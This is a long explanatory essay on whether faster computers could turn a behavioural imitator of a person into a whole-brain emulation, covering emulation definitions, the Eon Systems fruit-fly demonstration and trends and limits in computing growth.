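# Would a Million-Fold Gain in Computing Power Turn an Imitation of a Person into a Brain Emulation?

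## The argument and its terms

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which a computer program behaves as a particular brain does because it works internally the way that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for it in 2008, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Current models reproduce some behaviours of worms and flies, while work on human brains has not yet gone beyond proofs of concept.

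Programs that imitate people are common. A chatbot can answer in the style of a given author, and a video game can show a famous athlete moving roughly as he does in life. Some people expect these imitations to improve as computers get faster, until a good enough imitation of a person is an emulation of that person's brain. Others reply that a lack of computing speed is not what separates an imitation from an emulation. Following the dispute requires a little neuroscience and computing.

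### Neurons, chips and language models

Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives the usual outline of how a neuron, or nerve cell, works. Other neurons release chemicals called neurotransmitters onto its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The chemicals act on receptors there, channels open, and ions flow in and out, changing the electric charge inside the cell. If the change reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse, called an action potential or spike, down its axon, the long extension that carries signals away. At the end of the axon, the signal passes to the next neuron at a synapse, a small junction between the two cells. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses, according to NIH, the US government's medical research agency.

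A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest connectome so far of any whole brain, that of a male fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes how the team cut the fly's brain and nerve cord into very thin slices, scanned them with an electron microscope, and used artificial intelligence and human proofreaders to trace each cell through millions of images. Reconstructing the 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, and a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. Researchers would also need other measurements to learn how each neuron responds to its inputs, because a connectome is only a wiring diagram.

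Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is a step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second. A machine a million times faster would perform 1.5 quintillion (1.5 × 10^18) per second.

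People who expect that kind of growth usually cite Moore's law, though Bostrom remarks that its meaning is unclear. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. The doubling time is therefore ambiguous. So is the quantity that doubles, because a denser chip isn't necessarily faster. Bostrom restates the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, a form that applies directly to brain emulation. A million-fold gain takes about twenty doublings (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 20 years if computing power doubles every year, 30 if it doubles every eighteen months, and 40 if it doubles every two years.

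The imitations people now have in mind are mostly language models, which are programs that estimate what comes next in a text. Developers train a model by showing it an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to what the writers wrote. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so more computing power lets developers train a larger model on more text. The finished model writes by predicting a continuation, adding it to the text and predicting again. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from one person's diary and can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions.

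An *imitator* is a program that reproduces some of a person's or animal's behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. An *emulation* matches the behaviour because it reproduces the internal causal workings of the original at some chosen level of detail, which might be whole neurons and their connections or the molecules inside the cell. By these definitions, a working emulation is also an imitator. The dispute is over whether adding computation alone can turn an imitator into an emulation.

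### The Jerry Rice example

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on his blog Cold Takes, discusses "digital people", extremely detailed computer simulations of specific people that live in virtual surroundings and react to everything there as the real person would. To help readers picture this, he begins a thought experiment with the football player Jerry Rice as he appears in the video game *Madden NFL 98*. Karnofsky writes that this character was probably the best anyone in 1997 could do to simulate Rice in a football game. When the person playing isn't controlling him, the character runs, jumps, catches or drops the ball and takes tackles as much like the real Rice as the designers could manage.

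Later games made Rice more realistic. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine that the designers kept making the characters more realistic and expanding the game's world, until the simulated Rice gave interviews to virtual reporters, joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. Karnofsky concludes that the simulated Rice would then have "a mind that works just like the real Jerry Rice's".

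Karnofsky offers the story as an analogy to explain what a digital person would be, not as a forecast that faster consoles and more lifelike football games will eventually produce one. He stipulates the perfect Rice and doesn't say how the designers made him. In this story, they could have piled up animations and stored responses on ever larger machines, or they could have learned how Rice's brain works and programmed that.

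When Karnofsky turns to whether digital people are feasible, he is clear about which history he believes in. He would bet that they will eventually be possible, at least by scanning and simulating brains, and he breaks the job into four parts:

- neuroscientists observe and characterise the key details of what human brains do;
- programmers write software that simulates those details;
- a computer runs the software;
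- someone provides a good enough virtual body and environment, which could be quite simple.

He guesses that the neuroscience is the hard part and that today's hardware could already run a brain emulation. He says researchers can't simply copy a brain into a computer because they know relatively little about what the brain does. So although he described an imitation growing into a person, he doesn't think a lack of computing power is the main obstacle, and he may not think a million-fold gain is necessary.

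### The argument in four steps

The line of thought that the Rice story can suggest, when someone takes it as a forecast, runs like this:

1. Computing power will grow about a million-fold within some decades.
2. That is enough computing power for a whole-brain emulation.
3. What separates a convincing imitator of a person from an emulation of that person's brain is mainly the amount of computation.
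4. So, given the extra computing power, the imitator becomes an emulation.

The four steps are a reconstruction of a recurring line of thought. Karnofsky rejects the third, but the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt comes much closer to making the whole argument. In *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* (2009), she predicted the "mindclone", a digital double that combines a "mindfile" (a large stored record of a person) with "mindware" (software that brings the record to life). She compared the processing speed of her year-old computer with the number of connections in a human brain, and estimated that the computer had 1/100,000 of the capability of a human mind. A new computer would have 2/100,000. Someone who extrapolated in a straight line, she wrote, would expect to wait another 99,998 years. With a doubling every year, her table passes 100,000/100,000 in the sixteenth year, a row she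 labeled "MINDCLONE". If each doubling took two years, the wait would be 32 years.

The table tracks progress only in hardware, but its endpoint is a copy of a person's mind. Rothblatt described the transition as one "from chatbot infancy to human simulacra adulthood". Communications of the ACM quoted her giving an account very close to step 3, in which developers improve crude, chatbot-like mindware until it accurately reflects an individual's personality and mannerisms, and then "you end up with a mind-clone of the original individual".

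Rothblatt's claim differs slightly from step 3 in two ways. First, she counted software as a separate ingredient, though she expected it to advance at least as fast as the processors. Second, she thought a mindclone didn't require replicating the brain. In the comments under her article, a reader objected that nobody is close to cracking the neural code, the scheme by which a brain represents information, and asked how anyone could write a mindclone's software without it. Rothblatt answered that she would agree if the task were to replicate the brain, but that good enough databases, and clever enough software that mimics how people think and feel, would yield a "functional equivalent" of the mind.

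That reply is coherent and considerably weakens the reader's objection, but it abandons step 4. For Rothblatt, a superb imitator is already the goal, so it never has to become an emulation. Anyone who does want step 4 needs a reason to think that a program acquires the workings of a brain as its behaviour improves, and Rothblatt didn't try to supply one.

Optimism about hardware doesn't provide that reason. Bostrom was about as optimistic as anyone in the 1990s. Extrapolating from estimates of the brain's processing power, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, he expected hardware equal to a human brain before the end of the first quarter of this century, and possibly by 2004. Yet he treated software as a separate requirement. To build an intelligence by imitating how the brain functions, he wrote, one would need the right learning rules, a rich flow of sensory input and an adequate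 initial architecture, all on top of the fast computer. He thought cameras and microphones took care of the input. The architecture worried him more, since neuroscience could not yet say what structure a brain has at birth or how much of it a simulation must preserve. (And his target was human-level intelligence in general. A copy of one particular person would presumably ask for more.)

### Running an emulation and training one

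Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "a million times more computing power". The extra power could go into *running* an existing program or *training* a new one, and the argument makes a quite different claim in each case.

The **running claim** is that hardware a million times more powerful could run a whole-brain emulation. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument amount only to this claim. The **training claim** is that an imitator built with a million times more computation would itself become an emulation, which requires step 3.

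Suppose that the hardware is fast enough and that somebody hands the engineers a file with a complete and correct model of Jerry Rice's brain, covering every neuron, every synapse, and the rules by which they act and change. The engineers can then load the file and run it, so the running claim is true.

Without the file, the engineers still have their computer, every broadcast of Rice's games and every interview he gave. They train an imitator on this material, adjusting it until its output matches the recordings as closely as possible. The training never compares the inside of the program with the inside of Rice's head, because the recordings contain no measurements of his neurons. If several mechanisms would produce the same recorded behaviour, the training could arrive at any of them, including one that resembles no brain. The training claim may well be false, even though the computer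 is as powerful as before and the running claim is still true.

The training claim more or less implies the running claim, because developers run a model many times while training it. A computer that could train an emulation could therefore also run one, though perhaps slower than real time. Hardware forecasts provide, at best, evidence for the running claim, and that evidence does very little to support the training claim.

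Research groups have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, with heavily simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues class these runs as feasibility tests. The machines are roughly big enough for simulation at that coarse level of detail, but no human emulation has resulted, because the models remain "severely data-constrained". Researchers lack the measurements needed to determine what the simulated neurons and synapses should do.

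The main objection to the argument is that a faster computer can run a model of a brain, but somebody first has to find out which features of the brain matter, how they behave and what values they have in that particular brain. More computing power does not solve this *modelling problem* by itself, and a record of someone's behaviour may contain far too little information to solve it.

A serious reply to the words "by itself" is that computing power might help scientists do the missing neuroscience. Karnofsky gives a similar reason in Cold Takes for thinking that digital people could come within decades. He writes that neuroscientists don't seem anywhere near understanding the brain well enough, but that advanced artificial intelligence could dramatically speed up scientific research, including neuroscience. If he is right, more computation could lead to an emulation of Jerry Rice by way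 of a great deal of new knowledge about brains, but the video-game character would not have become that emulation.

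## What separates an imitation from an emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes one kind of machine do the work of another. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the word to brains and contrasts it with "simulation", which mimics only a system's outward results. An emulation also mimics the causes of those results, at a chosen level of detail.

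### The definitions

Sandberg and Bostrom add a stricter version in a footnote. They treat a system as a state, x, that changes from each moment to the next by a rule f, which also takes in the current input, I. A further rule, g, turns the state into an output, O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

In a brain, x would be the condition of all the neurons and synapses at time t. The rule f would be the biology that carries them into their next condition, and g the step from brain activity to speech and movement. A computer model has a state and rules of its own: X, F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F and f are also the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The relabelling lets a number in a computer's memory stand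 for the voltage across a cell membrane.)

Suppose two boxes each have a button and a lamp. The counting box counts presses from 0 to 3, then returns to 0, and its lamp is on when the count is odd. The switch box has one switch, which flips at every press, and its lamp is on when the switch is up. If the count starts at 0 and the switch starts down, the lamps always match after the same number of presses. The switch box therefore simulates the counting box perfectly but does not emulate it, because its two states can't be paired one-to-one with the counting box's four.

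Brains need a looser standard because, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until the two behave differently. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. By that rule, an emulation of Jerry Rice could give a different interview from the one Rice gives on the same afternoon, as long as it is one Rice might have given.

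Whether an emulation works depends on the level of detail it reproduces. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with stored bits and ignores the electronics underneath. This works because the details of the electric currents don't affect the logic, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They assume that the brain has a similar cut-off somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions. Its location is still unknown, and they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

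Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and then list the least that a model must have before they will class it as an emulation. They call this a "minimal brain emulation". The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), summarises the requirements:

- the model covers approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- an accurate connectome, down to single synapses, constrains its wiring;
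- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons, simplified units with no spatial shape that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- it operates on the timescale of neuronal spikes.

The threshold for "whole brain" has changed slightly, from at least 90% of the neurons in the full report to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website.

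All five requirements concern the inside of the model, so talking exactly like Rice doesn't help a program meet them. A model could also meet all five and behave like no known animal, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, as a separate quantity. This fits slightly awkwardly with their definition of an emulation, which requires matching outputs. A model that meets the minimum is best seen as a candidate for being a good emulation. The list also omits neuromodulation, the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a minimal emulation of a person might never form a new memory.

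### A diary, a games console and a giant table

Zanichelli and colleagues test the distinction on their example of a language model that has learned from one person's diary. If somebody asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from the physical trace it had left in that brain, or report having no such memory.

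Here the difference in mechanism does produce a difference in behaviour, though one that is easy to miss. A stranger who hears two charming stories about a childhood dog can't tell which one the program invented. The diarist's sister might, but only on the questions she happens to ask and knows the answers to. (People invent memories too, so a wrong answer isn't conclusive. An emulation of someone who misremembers a holiday should misremember it in the same way.)

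Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the fruit-fly demonstration discussed below, illustrates the difference with the Nintendo 64 game *Banjo-Kazooie*. A laptop can run the game through an emulator that recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware. If the emulator gets that logic right, the game behaves as it did on the original console, even in parts that the emulator's programmers never played. Suppose another programmer watches hours of *Banjo-Kazooie* and writes a look-alike from scratch. Her version might be indistinguishable from the original on every level she watched, but it would lack a secret room she never saw. It also couldn't run other Nintendo 64 games, while the emulator can run even those its makers have never heard of.

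Every emulation is an emulation of a particular thing. An emulator for a 1997 console could reproduce the Jerry Rice of *Madden NFL 98* exactly, but it would be emulating the console and only imitating the real Rice.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme imitator, a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two parties comes across as a sensible person. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line from it. It repeats the search after every remark, so it can answer anything for an hour just by looking up replies.

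In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against the idea that behaviour alone settles whether something is intelligent. He defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still process information differently. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour bears on its lack of intelligence, and the nature of its internal processes does not. This disagreement doesn't affect the question of emulation. Even if the table were intelligent and contained exactly what Rice would say, it would not be an emulation of Rice's brain, because nothing in it corresponds to what his neurons do.

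Nobody could build the table. If the questioner had only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would require 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A million times more memory would extend the conversation by two turns. Somebody would also have to fill in the answers, and for questions that Rice never faced, the only reliable source is Rice or something that already answers as he would. So the table is useful as a thought experiment about what "emulation" means, but we can learn little from it about how a real imitator would work. Practical imitators have to compress, and how brain-like a compressed imitator has to become is an open question.

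### The fruit fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 a San Francisco startup, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly in a sandpit. The fly walks towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats, while a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers next to it. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, presented the result as "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). "Uploading" is the popular word for making an emulation of a particular brain.

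The company explained the system two days later, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined together parts that other researchers had already published, along with a brain model whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. That model has about 140,000 point neurons with wiring from a fly connectome. A separate model covers part of the visual system. The body, called NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves inside a physics simulator. The parts work together in a loop:

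1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model computes how activity spreads from those neurons through the rest of the network.
3. The software reads the activity of a few selected output neurons and translates it into simple commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

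Each pass covers 15 milliseconds of the fly's time. The team acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step. A fly's brain controls its body largely through more than a thousand descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's demonstration uses a handful of them. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and a few others start the grooming of the antennae. Feeding depends on MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity affects movement.

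These neurons send something like "forward" or "left" to ready-made controllers in the body model, and the controllers move the legs. Other researchers' work had already enabled the body model to walk and groom in a lifelike way. In a real fly, Preserving Hope points out, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's system simulates none of them. The visual model contributes even less. Eon Systems calls the model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

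Eon's engineers compare the arrangement to driving. Someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a good deal about what a car will do without simulating each combustion in the engine. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also describes a simulation well, because the driver's model predicts the car's movements while leaving out the causes that produce them.

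Preserving Hope argues that because the ready-made controllers supply the lifelike movement, the fly in the video will look convincing as long as something switches on a suitable controller when it is needed. Replacing the brain model with a script of three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward) would leave the video looking much the same. The NeuroMechFly team had already done something close to this, publishing a video of the body navigating a virtual environment with no connectome involved.

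Other researchers made the same objection. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to NeuroMechFly in this way. The article also describes a virtual fly that walks under the control of a worm's connectome. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, adds that the sandpit may be so simple that only one action is correct at any moment. If so, the video can't show whether the brain model decides anything.

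These objections concern what the video can prove and leave open whether the brain model is any good. For feeding, at least, the model behaves differently from a random network, though a viewer of Eon's video can't see the difference. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) found that a taste of sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connections, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

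### What the 91% measured

Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but he didn't say how this was measured. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, says that Eon's technical post didn't explain the figure either.

The 91% figure probably comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the brain model's predictions against experiments and found that 91% agreed. The predictions concerned circuits for feeding and grooming, such as which neurons respond to sugar, or which ones make a fly extend its proboscis when an experimenter switches them on with light. The model had no body at that stage, so if this is the source, the figure doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly walks, grooms or finds its banana.

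The number needs careful interpretation even in its original setting. Many of the predictions come from a screen in which the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 effective types and wrongly predicted an effect for one other type. Shiu and colleagues report 84% agreement when the screen is left out.

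That is a respectable result for such a simple model. It is better evidence than the video because the experimenters intervened in the brain and compared the outcome with the model's prediction for the same intervention. A script with three rules has no neurons to switch on, so it could not be tested this way.

### Degrees of uploading

Eon Systems conceded much of the criticism in writing before most of the critics had published. It lists among the model's limitations the simplified neurons, the sparse connection between brain and body, and the near absence of learning, hormones and internal states. Internal states matter because a hungry fly and a full fly respond differently to the same sugar. Eon's engineers say nobody should yet take the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg noted that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories and that nobody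 had scanned the original fly's body. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

Andregg defended the word "uploaded". He told The Verge that he thinks there are different levels of uploading, and that nobody yet knows how much biology a model has to capture. Preserving Hope argues that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was Shiu's brain model before Eon gave it a body, and so is every model that uses anatomical wiring. The word would then no longer identify the field's goal.

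Andregg is right that emulation comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a dozen or so scales, and by their minimum Eon's brain model comes fairly close to qualifying. It covers nearly all the neurons of the central brain, takes its wiring from a connectome, and uses point neurons that fire spikes. It is weakest on cell types, since it treats every neuron alike except for its connections and whether it excites or inhibits others. (Shiu is also one of the five authors of the State of Brain Emulation report, which discloses that he holds equity in Eon.)

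Success at emulation comes in degrees, but it still has a minimum standard. Sandberg and Bostrom divide it into levels. The first are a parts list, a complete scan and a database of the brain's components, and they say explicitly that none of these is yet a successful emulation. The next level is a "functional brain emulation", which must produce a substantial range of the species' typical basic activity, such as patterns of sleep or wakefulness. In the model that Eon started from, every neuron has a baseline firing rate of zero, so the whole brain is silent without outside stimulation. That model seems to fall short of even this level, while "a real uploaded animal" suggests an emulation of one individual, which is two levels higher.

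### Whether perfect behaviour would be enough

People disagree about whether a model of a fly, or of Jerry Rice, that behaved correctly in every respect would still be missing anything. A *behavioural standard* requires only that the model would respond as the original would in every possible situation. Rothblatt's "functional equivalent" of a mind reflects a similar view. A *mechanistic standard* also requires the model's internal dynamics to match the original's.

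The behavioural standard is attractive because "every possible situation" covers so much, including the unrecorded childhood memory, the secret room in the game, and how the person would respond to grief, a new language or a blow on the head. A model that got all of this right would serve the person's friends and employers as well as the original did, since they know him only through his behaviour.

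The Carboncopies Foundation takes the mechanistic side. It would validate an emulation by checking that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as those in the living animal, including when the animal isn't performing a task. Without this test, the foundation argues, nobody can distinguish an emulation from a lookup table or a script. It also favors the test because people who want to upload themselves care about their thoughts, memories and feelings, some of which may never show in their behavior.

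The two standards clearly conflict over Block's table and the button boxes, where the behaviour is perfect by stipulation. Outside thought experiments, nobody can observe behaviour in every possible situation. A tester observes some thousands of responses and infers the rest. The inference is only as good as the reasons to think that the model will continue to behave as it has so far. Knowledge of the mechanism is one of the best such reasons, so even a person who cares only about behaviour has grounds to examine it. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) compares two weather models, one that extrapolates statistically from previous days and one that simulates currents in the atmosphere. Both might give the same forecast for tomorrow, but Linssen and Koene would expect a detailed model of the mechanism to cope better with conditions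 it had not been adjusted for.

Supporters of the mechanistic standard can't test everything either, because they can't compare every neuron in every state. They also have to decide which level of detail counts. In practice, both camps would want evidence about the model's internal workings and its behavior.

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, sketch what such evidence could look like for a human emulation. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's. Tests of the network would compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how activity in different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults that a conversation might not. For example, if the software updates its neurons too infrequently, the neurons begin to fire in artificial synchrony.

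Tests of the person would use standard psychological tests. One is the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" while ignoring its meaning. Others measure planning, working memory, language and motor skill. Linssen and Koene add personalised tests, such as recalling private memories or showing expertise in the person's own field. The emulation's results should match the original person's. If the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be too, and a sudden improvement in reading would count against it.

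There is no agreed set of tests for an emulation's fidelity. Linssen and Koene say it is unclear which tests are strictly necessary, which ones overlap and what score would be good enough. Researchers can't yet generally tell what a pattern of spikes means, so a mismatch in the network may be hard to interpret. Being uploaded might also change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing straight afterwards. They conclude that passing a comprehensive set of tests is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient.

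People who hold different standards would still disagree about a very good imitator. If a language model passed every psychological test in Rice's name and satisfied his family for a year, someone who holds the behavioural standard would grow steadily more confident that it was good enough, but would still worry about the questions nobody had asked. Someone who holds the mechanistic standard could not run the network tests, because the model has no counterparts to Rice's neurons whose firing could be compared with his.

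## Whether computing power will grow a million-fold

Whichever standard an emulation has to meet, the argument from faster hardware starts with a forecast that computing power will grow about a million-fold within some decades. The twenty doublings that this requires take 30 to 40 years at the doubling times usually given for Moore's law, and 50 if each one takes two and a half years. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, the number of years t satisfies gᵗ = 10⁶, which gives

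t = 6 / log₁₀ g

With four-fold growth a year, t is 6/0.602, or 10 years.

People use "Moore's law" to describe growth in at least four quantities: the transistors on a chip, the computation a dollar buys, the speed of the fastest supercomputer, and the computation used to train the largest AI models. These quantities grow at such different rates that applying one's rate to another can shift the projected date of a million-fold gain by forty years.

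### Four quantities and their growth rates

Transistors are the tiny switches that chips compute with, and the number on a chip is the measure closest to what Moore counted. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, put 15.3 billion on its P100 of 2016 and 208 billion on the Blackwell chips it announced in 2024. That is a doubling every 2.1 years, close to Moore's 1975 prediction, and at that rate a million-fold gain would take 42 years. But a Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon. If we count only one of them, the doubling time is nearly three years and a million-fold gain would take 57 years.

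Computation per dollar has grown faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate a million-fold gain takes 35 years, and the 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year gives anything from 27 to 45. The growth came in spurts. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one big change of chip generation would be a thin basis for a 35-year forecast, but a longer comparison agrees. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip of 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That works out at 37 times more per dollar in nine years, again a doubling about every 1.7 years. (These are peak speeds from specification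 sheets, and the prices leave out the rest of the server.)

Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. In November 2020, Japan's Fugaku ranked first at 442 petaflop/s, or 442 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (TOP500, 2020). The leader in November 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2,198 petaflop/s. This five-fold gain in six years is 31% a year, and at that rate a million-fold gain would take 52 years. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew somewhat faster over the same period, from 2,430 petaflop/s to 19,570, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). At that rate, 42% a year, a million-fold gain would take 40 years.

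Supercomputers used to improve much faster than they do now. LineShine is about 1.5 million times as fast as the 1997 machine that Bostrom took as his baseline. That gain took less than 29 years, with speed doubling about every 17 months. Since 2020, the speed of the fastest machine has doubled every 31 months.

Part of the slowdown comes from a change in what people buy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) counts just 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten since June. The list's organisers, whom 翁 cites, think growth has moved to large AI clusters. The biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the site's peak is around 1.5 × 10²¹, nearly 700 times LineShine's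 measured speed. This overstates the gap, because the TOP500 test requires 64-bit numbers, which take more work. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown five-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four-fold to six-fold. At those rates, a million-fold gain takes eight to ten years. According to Epoch AI's data, the image-recognition program AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train in 2012, and the language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, a billion-fold increase in under 13 years.

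### How much of the growth comes from spending

Developers have achieved five-fold annual growth mostly by spending more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper computation, which is close to the measured improvement in chips. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiplications, spending accounts for 78% of the growth (log 3.5 / log 5).

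If that mix continued, a million-fold gain would consist of a 47,000-fold increase in the training budget and a 21-fold fall in the price of computation. A training budget of $100 million today would grow to $4.7 trillion.

The extra money buys more chips and more time on them. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth in training computation to the number of chips, depending on how many of the top models are included. Training runs have also grown longer, by about 1.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI credits with a third of the scaling since 2018. They can't keep lengthening for much longer, because leading models will reach about nine months around 2027 on current trends. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, presumably because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. If nothing replaced the lost factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year,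 and a million-fold gain would take eleven years instead of nearly nine.

### What could stop the growth

Shrinking transistors can't supply a million-fold gain. To fit a million times as many onto a flat chip, engineers would have to pack them a thousand times more closely in each direction. Neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips are roughly 50 nanometres apart, and a thousandth of that is 0.05 nanometres, about a quarter of the width of a silicon atom. Even a spacing of 5 nanometres, which would be extremely hard to manufacture, would give only a hundred-fold gain.

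For decades, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s, when lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* links this breakdown to slower growth in computing power on the TOP500 list from 2008. LineShine's processors run at only 1.55 gigahertz, slower than those in many laptops, and the machine gets its speed from 13.8 million processor cores working at once.

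There is also a minimum energy for computing in the usual way. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73.28 billion operations per second for each watt, or one operation for every 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. That is nearly five billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, but an operation on 64-bit numbers erases more than one bit. If it erased only 64, efficiency could still improve about 74-million-fold. But ordinary circuits discard intermediate results at almost every step, and a 64-bit multiplication may involve something like 10,000 erasures. In that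 case, efficiency could improve about 475,000-fold, a little less than half of a million-fold gain. Real switches also need more than the minimum energy, or random heat will flip them.

Landauer's limit isn't an obstacle for the next decade or two, but a million-fold gain in energy efficiency would reach it unless engineers changed how circuits work. Reversible computing, in which circuits avoid erasing information, could in principle get below the limit. Engineers have built small prototypes, but none yet competes with an ordinary processor.

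Electricity becomes a constraint much earlier. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, so a million LineShines would draw 42 terawatts, about twelve times the world's average electricity generation. Running the same computation on one gigawatt, a level the largest AI data centres are approaching, would require hardware 30,000 times as efficient as KAIROS. Efficiency improved 3.5-fold in the six years between Fugaku and LineShine. At that pace, a 30,000-fold improvement would take 49 years.

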